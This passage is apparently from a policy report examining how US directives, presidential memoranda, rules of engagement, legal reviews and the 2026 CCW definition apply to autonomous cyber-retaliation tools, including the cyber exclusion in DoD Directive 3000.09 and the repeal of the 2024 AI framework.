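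### No ban and no human in the loop

Even senior officers have misread the directive. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an attack. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, favoured the same requirement for lethal force against people and thought it consistent with current policy. Allen quotes both men in his CSIS article and corrects them. The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the loop".

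Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, said the same in an interview with Allen, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Some people inside the department had believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons, while people outside feared that the Pentagon was building "killer robots in the basement". The revision was meant partly to clear up this confusion, but it apparently did not fully succeed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders still cite a requirement that does not exist.

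The directive's 2023 text sets requirements for AI in weapon systems, including tests of its robustness, but does not cover AI outside them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

Ending the cyber exclusion would subject autonomous cyber systems to the directive's human judgment standard, its testing requirements and, for some tools, its senior reviews. These would apply to the system as a whole, so once the Pentagon had approved and fielded it, the system could still strike back in seconds without anyone reviewing the particular case. Someone who believes the directive contains a human-in-the-loop rule will wrongly assume that ending the exclusion would require a person to approve every retaliatory strike.

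### The wording of the cyber exclusion

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive apply to force that is "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic". They therefore cover a weapon that only jams or disables equipment, and they would probably cover cyber tools too if they did not exclude them by name. The 2012 text excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations", and the 2023 text excludes "cyberspace capabilities".

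The 2012 wording excludes only a cyberspace system used for a cyberspace operation. A drone that carries equipment for breaking into wireless networks is hard to describe as a cyberspace system, so its designers would have had a weak claim to the exclusion. The 2023 text refers to a capability, which can be a single component, so it more easily exempts the equipment on board, however the drone itself is classified.

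It is unclear whether anyone intended that difference. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's own news report, stated that the core of the directive was unchanged. Scharre, who set out to flag only the most significant changes, annotated the list of exclusions but did not comment on the cyber exclusion. The new phrase may have been just a tidier name for the same tools.

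The 2023 glossary defines neither "cyberspace capabilities" nor "force". Read very broadly, the exclusion could exempt almost every modern weapon from the directive, because almost all of them depend on software. The sensible reading limits it to tools designed to create their effect in or through computer networks. That leaves out a missile's guidance program, which creates its effect through the missile. The directive also requires the department to test whether an armed drone can resist hacking, but this rule is about protecting weapons from cyberattack and doesn't apply to weapons that carry one out.

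The 2023 text also adds an exclusion for systems "that are not weapon systems". This probably changed little, as the directive was about weapon systems from the start. But a cyber tool can now fall outside the directive either under the cyber exclusion or because it is not a weapon system. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* quotes military guidance that "[n]ot all cyber capabilities" are weapons or weapon systems. A tool that is not a weapon system would stay outside the directive even if the cyber exclusion ended.

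### Possible reasons for the exclusion

Neither version gives a reason for excluding cyber tools, and the Pentagon does not appear to have given one elsewhere in public, so the available explanations come from journalists and analysts. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the exclusion gave military programmers more freedom to automate, so that officials could launch operations faster, and mentioned a shortage of specialists who could do the work by hand. It cited Plan X, a Pentagon programme to build a command system for cyber operations. In the programme's call for proposals, the Pentagon asked how planners could mark actions for software to carry out "without operator monitoring". The Pentagon clearly wanted this kind of automation when it issued the directive, but that does not prove it excluded cyber tools for this reason.

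The need for speed during an attack is a weak reason to exclude anything from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. The directive does not require a person to approve each strike, and its senior reviews take place long before a weapon is used in combat. It exempts supervised missile defences from those reviews, but still requires the Pentagon to test them and design them for appropriate human judgment.

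Speed of development is a better reason for the exclusion. Malware often relies on a flaw in somebody else's software, which the owner may fix at any time. Two rounds of approval by busy Pentagon officials could easily take longer than the malware remains usable. Officials could reduce this delay by approving the system that launches the malware, together with limits on its targets and effects, and letting programmers replace individual tools within those limits. Allen proposed something similar for machine-learning weapons, which engineers have to retrain as conditions change. Under that proposal, reviewers would approve the process for making updates and specify which new features required another review.

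The burden of senior review would also fall on a limited set of tools. When military hackers build malware for a particular network, it is semi-autonomous as long as it engages only the targets they selected, so it would not need the review. The delay would mostly affect software that chooses its own targets, where a second opinion is most valuable.

Allen gave a different explanation, grouping cyber weapons with missile defences as autonomous systems that dozens of militaries already used and broadly accepted. That is plausible for software that blocks connections or removes malware from a military's own computers, but no comparable public record exists for software that retaliates against other people's computers. The comparison also weakens the case for excluding cyber weapons completely, because the directive exempts missile defences only from the senior review.

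The drafters may also have found the vocabulary of weapons a poor fit for software. An "engagement" normally involves a person or a piece of equipment and some physical damage, whereas malware may copy a file, alter a record or lie dormant for a year. A limit on geographic area is hard to apply to code that moves between servers in several countries. These are good reasons to write separate standards for software, but they do not show that such standards are impossible. The excluded networks and clean shutdown that DARPA wanted for HACCS are close equivalents of the directive's limits on area and time. The directive also already covers weapons that do no physical damage, such as some kinds of electronic attack.

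The Pentagon may also have made the exclusion because it thought its other rules for cyber operations were enough. That would be the most defensible reason, but only if those rules require comparable testing and review.

### Three questions for any tool

The directive covers a tool only if the tool is a weapon system, applies force and is not a cyberspace capability. The first condition is often the hardest to judge. The 2023 text takes its definition of a weapon system from the Pentagon's dictionary, which describes one in terms of weapons and the things needed to use them, so one still has to decide what counts as a weapon.

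Malware that wipes the supposed attacker's disks is probably a weapon system, because its purpose is to do damage. Whether it applies force is debatable, but the directive counts jamming as non-kinetic force, so it is hard to see why destroying a computer's contents would not count. The directive does not cover the malware because it is plainly a cyberspace capability, but probably would if such capabilities were not excluded.

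Even without the exclusion, this malware might avoid the senior review. The Pentagon could argue that it qualifies for the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. A computer is equipment, but the data on it arguably is not, so deleting files could oddly require more senior approval than ruining the machine. The exemption also requires compliance with a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, and it is not obvious that software would qualify. It is also not obvious that a strike is non-lethal when the software cannot detect whether it is disabling a hospital. The exemption for supervised local defence would be harder to claim, because it is for intercepting attacks and requires an operator who can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A strike that disables a server abroad after the theft has finished does not intercept an attack.

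Software that automatically publishes evidence about an intruder is more clearly outside the directive. It may seriously harm a suspect's reputation or start a diplomatic crisis, but a tool for releasing documents is not a weapon system and does not apply force in any ordinary sense. It is arguably a cyberspace capability, since it works through a network, but the directive would not cover it even if the Pentagon ended the cyber exclusion. Software that publishes working attack code is a borderline case, because it would give a weapon to anyone who downloaded the code.

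The directive can cover some parts of a drone and exclude others. If a drone carries both missiles and equipment for breaking into an enemy's radar network, the directive covers the drone and its missiles but excludes the intrusion equipment. If the drone carries only the intrusion equipment, it may also be excluded as an "unarmed platform". But if the same drone jammed the radar with radio noise, the directive would cover it, because jamming is electronic attack. Both methods disable the radar, so a designer who could choose between them would have an incentive to choose the one with less oversight, although there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

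The strongest challenge to the exclusion is malware that causes an explosion, for instance by making a chemical plant's controls raise the pressure in a tank. Such malware is a weapon by any reasonable definition, and its force is physical and possibly lethal. The directive would cover a missile that blew up the same tank, but it excludes the malware solely because it arrives through a network. The exclusion has no exception for physical effects, so the fact that the directive applies to kinetic force is only a weak argument for covering the malware. If the exclusion were removed, malware that could select the plant by itself would need both senior reviews, because the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force could not apply.

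| Tool | Weapon system? | Applies force? | Cyberspace capability? | Covered by the 2023 text? | If the exclusion ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware that wipes a supposed attacker's disks | Probably | Arguably, non-kinetic | Yes | No | Probably covered, perhaps without senior review |
| Software that publishes evidence | No | No | Arguable | No | Still not covered |
| Drone with missiles and intrusion equipment | Yes | Yes | Only the equipment | Yes, except the equipment | Probably covered as a whole |
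| Drone with intrusion equipment only | Depends on the equipment | Arguably, non-kinetic | The equipment is | Probably not | Covered if the equipment is a weapon |
| Malware that causes an explosion | Yes | Yes, kinetic | Yes | No | Covered, with senior review if it selects the target |

Some automated retaliation would stay outside the directive even if the cyber exclusion ended, for the same reason that publication would. A beacon hidden in a stolen file acts on a stranger's computer but is hard to call a weapon. The HACCS program is a closer case, but the Pentagon could reasonably describe it as a tool for cleaning up infections. A rule for weapons does not suit these tools well.

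### The overdue update and the 2027 defence bills

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by 2 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version without publishing it. If it issued one, the law required it to inform the defence committees within 30 days. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

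The order does not mention the cyber exclusion, and it can support either a stricter or a looser directive. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and making sure AI is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system that struck back by itself could meet that definition if an officer could watch it and correct it afterwards, even though the correction would come too late to protect the hospital.

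Critics expected the directive to become looser. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to drop contract safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would prevent a hurried revision from harming Americans and allies. Breaking Defense called the directive's fate a "big unanswered question". These worries about a short deadline are reasonable, but they do not show what the new text contains.

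Proposals for the update have concentrated on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed treating a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. For automated retaliation, reviewers would then examine detection and attribution together with the malware. This would be an improvement because most of the errors arise before the malware is sent. But the new definition would not help if the directive still excluded the whole chain as a cyberspace capability.

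Congress has also been working on the directive through its annual defence bills. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 bill would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Supporters of the measure were concerned about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the measure would be a "big change". The Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July. Both were committee versions at that stage, and the two chambers must agree on a single text before anything becomes law.

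Neither approach would necessarily reach cyber tools. A requirement to cover mission planning leaves the cyber exclusion in place unless the final law or the Pentagon removes it. If the new rules covered planning software regardless of the weapon involved, they would apply to a program that recommended servers for people to attack, but might still not apply to one that attacked the servers on its own.

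The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate proposal introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would regulate the department's use of AI more generally. Such a law could cover an AI agent that traces stolen files and strikes back, whether or not the agent counted as a weapon. But it might not cover a fixed rule that sends malware to whatever address appears in the log, because that rule needs no AI.

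## Other United States rules that apply to autonomous cyber operations

A cyber tool that Directive 3000.09 excludes must still comply with other US rules. Presidential orders set who may approve an operation, rules of engagement let commanders defend their units, lawyers review some tools before use, and the Pentagon must tell Congress about some operations afterwards. Several of these rules are secret. Officials wrote most of them for operations that people plan and carry out, so they seldom address software that launches a strike on its own. For automated retaliation, the main issue is whether a rule requires a person to review the particular response or allows it to be authorised in advance.

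### Approval by the president and the Pentagon

From October 2012 to August 2018, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) governed US cyber operations. It was secret, but The Guardian published the text, leaked by Edward Snowden, in June 2013. The president had to approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Agencies also had to make reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, the owner and location of the targeted machines, and anyone else the operation might affect. The software in the hospital case could not have done much of this.

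PPD-20 allowed the secretary of defense or another agency head to order a defensive strike outside government networks in an emergency, if there was no time to reach the president. That official first had to find that the strike was necessary to prevent deaths or lasting national damage, that ordinary network defence would not be enough, and that significant consequences were unlikely. These findings concerned a particular emergency, so in practice a person had to review the response. But the president could also approve operations in advance, and PPD-20 did not require a second presidential approval for those.

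President Trump replaced PPD-20 in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is also secret. In a March 2020 speech, Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* reports that it let the Pentagon and US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, start operations without first getting White House approval. The Biden administration later began a review of these powers. No revision from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, but a new version could also be secret.

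Delegation moves a decision from the president to the secretary, and perhaps on to a commander, but does not by itself let software make it. A commander who holds the authority might still be able to approve a whole class of responses in advance, though it is unclear from public descriptions of NSPM-13 whether it allows this. The number of operations makes pre-authorisation attractive. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), or about 22 a day. That total includes defensive work, much of which probably needed no special approval. Officers could review 22 operations a day, but the weaker detector in the invented example would prompt 110 strikes a day on a single network.

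Congress added another kind of standing approval in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. If the president and the secretary of defense find that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an active, systematic and ongoing campaign of cyberattacks, they may authorise Cyber Command to take proportionate action against the campaign in foreign networks. One finding can therefore support many operations, but it does not help determine whether a particular server is part of the campaign.

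The clearest public requirement that a person approve a cyber operation beforehand applies to private companies. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum from August, creates a programme that lets vetted companies break into or disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems under government supervision. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every "cyber operations package", and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has exceeded its approval, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it.

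*Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, finds that this process echoes NSPM-13 in many respects. If so, people may also approve military operations package by package, but public texts don't confirm this. Even then, a package might cover an AI agent's attack on a list of servers without specifying each step. The programme also has a weakness in attribution, because officials must assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. A careful official who followed that rule could still approve a strike on a foreign intelligence service, believing it was a criminal gang.

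### Self-defence under the rules of engagement

A commander whose unit is under attack does not have to wait for this approval. The standing rules of engagement, issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give unit commanders the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The best-known version dates from 2005, and only part of it is public. Its instructions on information operations, the category that then included attacks on computer networks, are secret.

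The public part defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force, including force to impede a mission. Copying files would not normally qualify, so the theft through the hospital's server would probably not trigger this right, but malware shutting down a warship's radar probably would. Any response must be necessary and proportionate.

These rules assume that a commander judges whether a hostile act has occurred, but the public text does not clearly require the commander to make that judgment after the attack begins. A commander might therefore argue that software may strike back automatically, just as missile defences fire automatically. The comparison works fairly well for software that blocks malicious traffic. It is weaker for software that attacks the apparent source, because a missile defence destroys the missile itself, while the software may hit a relay that belongs to someone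 innocent. It would also be hard to show that the strike was necessary if blocking had already ended the danger.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, its guide to the law of armed conflict for its lawyers and commanders, distinguishes the defence of a unit from the defence of the nation. Its chapter on cyber operations says the US president would generally decide whether to invoke the national right of self-defence. MonsterMind would have guarded the whole country's networks, so a system like it could not easily rely on a unit commander's authority and would presumably have needed the president's approval in advance.

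### Legal review of cyber tools

Pentagon policy requires lawyers to review a weapon before the department acquires it, mainly to check that the law of war does not prohibit it outright. The *Law of War Manual* extends this to weapons that use cyber capabilities, but leaves the Army, Navy and Air Force departments to specify which cyber tools need a review. An Air Force instruction from 2011, since replaced, required one for software intended to disrupt, damage or destroy an adversary's systems or data. It exempted software intended solely to give access to a system for collecting data. Under that wording, malware that wipes disks would need a review, but a beacon probably would not. Software that publishes evidence would fall outside the definition.

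The review could still be a serious obstacle to automated retaliation. The law of war prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a lawyer might well conclude that this prohibition covers software that hit the right party in 7 per cent of its strikes. But the lawyer examines the tool and its intended use, usually long before anyone uses it. Once the tool passes, this rule does not require a person to look at each strike.

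AI agents that write their own code make legal review harder to apply. The Air Force instruction also covered tools that the service had modified. If every program an agent writes counts as a modified weapon, lawyers would have to review code it wrote seconds earlier, which would defeat the purpose of automating the work. If only the agent counts as a weapon, they would approve it without knowing what code it will write. No public rule appears to settle this. A workable compromise would be to review the agent together with fixed limits on what its code may do.

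Under the manual's cyber chapter, cyberattacks in war must also follow the ordinary rules on choosing targets and limiting civilian harm. In the Pentagon's view, those rules bind people, because a weapon cannot have legal obligations. A commander who switches on retaliatory software therefore remains responsible for using it lawfully. This responsibility gives the commander a reason to find out what the software is likely to hit, but under the manual it does not include a duty to approve each strike.

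### Notices to Congress

Two provisions of Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing. Under section 395, it must report a sensitive military cyber operation within 48 hours of carrying it out. An offensive or defensive operation qualifies if the armed forces intend it to affect a terrorist organisation or a country with which the United States is not openly fighting, and it carries at least a medium level of a listed risk, such as collateral damage or political retaliation.

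This definition fits automated retaliation poorly because it depends on intent. If officers build a system to strike Russian intelligence and it hits a hospital, the Pentagon should still report the strike, because the officers intended an effect against a country. The duty to report is less clear if a fixed rule sends malware to whatever address appears in the log. The stronger reading is that whoever ordered retaliation against foreign attackers intended effects abroad, wherever the attackers turned out to be. But the Pentagon could argue that it intended no effect against a country because nobody chose one. Congress could remove the doubt by making the duty depend on where the effect occurred.

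Section 396 requires the Pentagon to report each quarter the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended as weapons. The Pentagon must also report within 48 hours when it uses an approved capability as a weapon. Neither section applies to covert action, which has its own reporting rules.

Both 48-hour deadlines start after the operation, so neither requires anyone to review a response before it takes effect. They do require a person to learn of a strike within two days and describe it to people outside the department. A system that sent malware to dozens of strangers' computers a day would generate a conspicuous number of reports, if its operators recognised what it had done. If the software recorded the strike on the hospital as a successful hit on an intruder, the notice could repeat the mistake. The public would probably not find out either way, because such notices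 are normally classified.

### The 2024 safeguards for self-spreading malware

One US policy dealt directly with AI-driven malware. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as Memorandum 25, set a policy for AI in military and intelligence work. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) supplied the detailed rules. It banned some uses of AI and labelled others "high-impact", which agencies could pursue if they followed a minimum set of safeguards.

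The high-impact list included operating or deploying malware designed to let AI do any of three things with no person overseeing it: produce or change code when the result might behave in ways nobody intended, spread by itself, or physically damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. The framework did not ban these uses. It also would not have covered a worm like Welchia, which used no AI.

Before using such malware, an agency had to assess its risks, test it in a realistic setting and train its operators. The agency could proceed only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the malware. The agency also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of the AI's decisions or actions. Even if the malware was designed to run without human oversight, a person could still choose the network,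 set the limits and watch the results. The framework was stricter about nuclear weapons, where it banned agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions. It had no similar rule for malware.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if the safeguard would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon was also to publish the number of its waivers each year, though this would not have shown which tools they covered.

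The framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyberspace capabilities. The framework probably still covered malware, though someone could have argued that malware was a weapon and so fell under neither text. That reading would have left the malware clause with little effect at the Pentagon, the agency most likely to use such weapons.

The high-impact list also included using AI as the only means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis. Software that attributed an attack and published its conclusion without human help could easily have fit that description. The framework therefore covered a kind of automated retaliation that the weapons rules do not.

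### The repeal of Memorandum 25

NSPM-11, the June 2026 order to update Directive 3000.09, also rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The framework was almost certainly part of that guidance, because the White House had issued it to carry out Memorandum 25. The special safeguards for AI-driven malware therefore ended, at least as a government-wide requirement.

NSPM-11 ordered two replacements within 90 days, by about 3 September. The director of the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems were to issue one of them, a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-established that committee, whose members include Pentagon and intelligence officials. The other replacement was a classified annex on sensitive issues. Neither document appears to be public. The annex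 may exist, and it may contain rules for malware because such rules would naturally go in a secret document, but outsiders cannot assume either.

The new policy may resemble the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies, because NSPM-11 calls for consistency with them where appropriate. Those rules also have a high-impact category, with requirements for testing and human oversight. A policy that followed them closely might restore many of the old safeguards but not the clause on malware. NSPM-11 also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks and standard methods for testing AI.

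*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticised the order for repealing a detailed framework without providing another. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, was more favourable. Horowitz, the former official responsible for the 2023 directive, saw more continuity than change and welcomed the emphasis on commanders' accountability, but questioned whether people would trust the administration to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, took the order to mean that AI must be tested before deployment, monitored in use and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

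EPIC has the better argument on malware. Holding a commander accountable after a bad strike may make the next commander more careful, but the repealed framework set out what agencies should check before releasing malware. An off switch is also of limited use once a system's malware has spread to computers the operator does not control.

### How far the Pentagon follows its AI principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, which also apply to cyber tools that use AI. AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "responsible" and "governable" principles are the most relevant here. The first requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care. The second requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences and that people can disengage or deactivate. Neither requires a person to approve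 a particular action. In 2021 the department added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice, which include continuous monitoring.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this was working. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some for identifying targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were in a memo, not a binding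 department instruction.

Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The answers about monitoring are still worrying for automated retaliation, because without monitoring operators may never discover strikes on relays.

The office that promotes the principles is also small. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions as of February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes GAO's findings, adds that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing problem, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

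Under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, as GAO describes it, "responsible AI" now means using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This change concerns suppliers' power to restrict how the Pentagon uses their models. It does not repeal the 2020 principles, but it gives project teams little reason to spend more time on monitoring or testing.

### The rules compared

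The last column of this table shows whether advance approval of a class of responses is enough, or whether a person must review each response.

| Rule and status | What triggers it | Who decides | Does pre-authorisation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPD-20 (leaked; replaced in 2018) | Operations likely to have significant consequences | President; an agency head in an emergency | Yes, if the president approved in advance; the emergency exception needed findings on the case |
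| NSPM-13 (secret) | Military cyber operations | Secretary of defense, under delegated authority | Unknown |
| August 2026 memorandum on private companies (public, with a secret annex) | Each package of operations against foreign criminal groups | Two executive directors, but not for operations likely to kill or amount to force | Only for actions within an approved package |
| Standing rules of engagement (partly secret) | A hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent | Unit commander | Arguable for blocking, doubtful for striking the apparent source |
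| Legal review (policy public, results mostly secret) | Acquiring or modifying a cyber weapon | Military lawyers | Yes, once the tool has passed |
| *Law of War Manual*, cyber chapter (public) | Cyber operations in armed conflict; national self-defence | Commanders; generally the president for national self-defence | Not excluded, but commanders remain responsible |
| Section 395 (public law, notices normally secret) | A sensitive military cyber operation | Pentagon notifies Congress within 48 hours | Not relevant, as the duty arises afterwards |
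| Section 396 (public law, notices normally secret) | Legal reviews of cyber weapons, and their use | Pentagon notifies Congress quarterly, and within 48 hours of use | Not relevant, as it requires no approval |
| AI principles (public) | Any Pentagon use of AI | Project teams and commanders | Yes, if people can still switch the system off |
| 2024 framework (public; rescinded in 2026) | High-impact AI, including some malware | The agency; its chief AI officer for waivers | Probably, with testing and appropriate oversight |
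| Replacement policy and annex under NSPM-11 (no public text) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

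## Rules on autonomy in other states and international forums

Outside the United States, rules on military autonomy seldom mention cyber tools, either to include or to exclude them. The draft rules on autonomous weapons might cover some malware by implication. The broader declarations on military AI cover much more malware but are not binding. Japan's 2025 law on active cyber defence instead regulates the act of entering and disabling a computer, regardless of the software used.

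### The definition agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty to which they add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on the elements of a future text. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, sets out the definition in paragraph 25. A lethal autonomous weapon system combines weapons and technological components and can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without its operator intervening.

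The words about loss of life were added to the definition after GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, which said that using a system only to damage objects or injure people did not exclude it. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, lists China, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States among the countries that wanted to keep the word "lethal". Brazil, New Zealand and Switzerland were among those that thought it unnecessary, partly because the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill. The dispute matters a great deal for cyber tools because most malware damages data or machines and does not come close to killing anyone.

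Neither the December draft nor paragraph 25 mentions cyberspace, and no state is known to have asked the group to include cyber tools or leave them out. The United States excludes cyber tools from its directive, but the American proposals that other delegations discussed on 31 August concerned other wording. One example was replacing "a human" with "a human being", according to the transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A manual that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, presented to delegates that year has scenarios for air, land and sea, according to the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

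The omission persists despite warnings. UNIDIR held a meeting on cyber operations, AI and autonomy in November 2015. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017) then argued that autonomy mattered for offensive cyber operations as well as for physical weapons, and that combining the two could create new vulnerabilities.

One likely reason for the silence is that the UN discusses state conduct in cyberspace in a different forum. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the first substantive meeting of the newest such forum, held in New York in July 2026. The agenda covered threats, voluntary norms and international law, and one of the forum's working groups deals with emerging threats and new technology. Software that retaliates automatically belongs in both forums, so each can easily leave the subject to the other.

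### Malware that cuts a hospital's power

Suppose retaliatory software traces an attack to a hospital's network and sends malware that shuts down the building's electrical controls. The backup generator fails and a patient on a ventilator dies. The software chose the target, and nobody approved the strike. Whether paragraph 25 covers this system depends on three points.

The definition applies only if the malware is a weapon, and it leaves that question open. If the malware is a weapon, the definition probably covers the rest of the system too. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final text requires only that they operate together. Sari argues that this looser wording could cover a network of sensors and software whose roles change from one attack to the next. Detection and attribution software would then count as parts of the weapon, which makes sense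 because the fatal mistake in this example occurs there.

The system must also be capable of engaging a target in a way that results in death. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or primary function. Malware could therefore meet the test even if its designers meant only to disable an intruder's relay. A government could still object that the malware engaged a control computer and that the power cut caused the death. That distinction is weak when the target is a hospital, but most governments would probably insist on some limit of this kind, because without one the definition would cover almost any malware that can reach an electrical control system.

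Finally, the convention applies only in armed conflict. Much of the spying and sabotage that might set off automated retaliation happens in peacetime, when the definition would not apply however many people died. The wording could cover the hospital strike in a war, but that would be a surprising use of a text that governments negotiated with drones and missiles in mind. The definition does not cover malware that only wipes an intruder's files or software that publishes evidence.

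Approving a class of targets in advance would not exclude a system from the definition. Paragraph 25 excludes systems whose targets people have chosen, including a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this meant a group the people responsible for the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation, not a category from which the system chooses. Directive 3000.09 makes a very similar distinction in the United States.

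The December draft called for limits on the types of targets and on the duration, area and number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the system or make it neutralise itself. It also said that a system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. If covered, an AI agent free to choose its own route through other people's networks would have difficulty meeting those conditions.

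None of this clearly requires a person to review each strike. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the elements to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand, and not to require constant direct control. The chair agreed to record the statement, which does not amount to endorsing it. But the text refers to human judgment and control without saying when a person must exercise them, so Türkiye's reading is plausible.

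### The November 2026 decision

The elements went to a review conference of the convention's parties, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The conference endorsed the elements and told the expert group to turn them into a text by consensus, but did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and is to report in 2028 and recommend what legal form the text should take.

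This goes a step further than the group's last mandate, which was only to formulate elements, but the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The United States had proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted to draft a binding protocol within a year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The conference's final document does not name the objectors.

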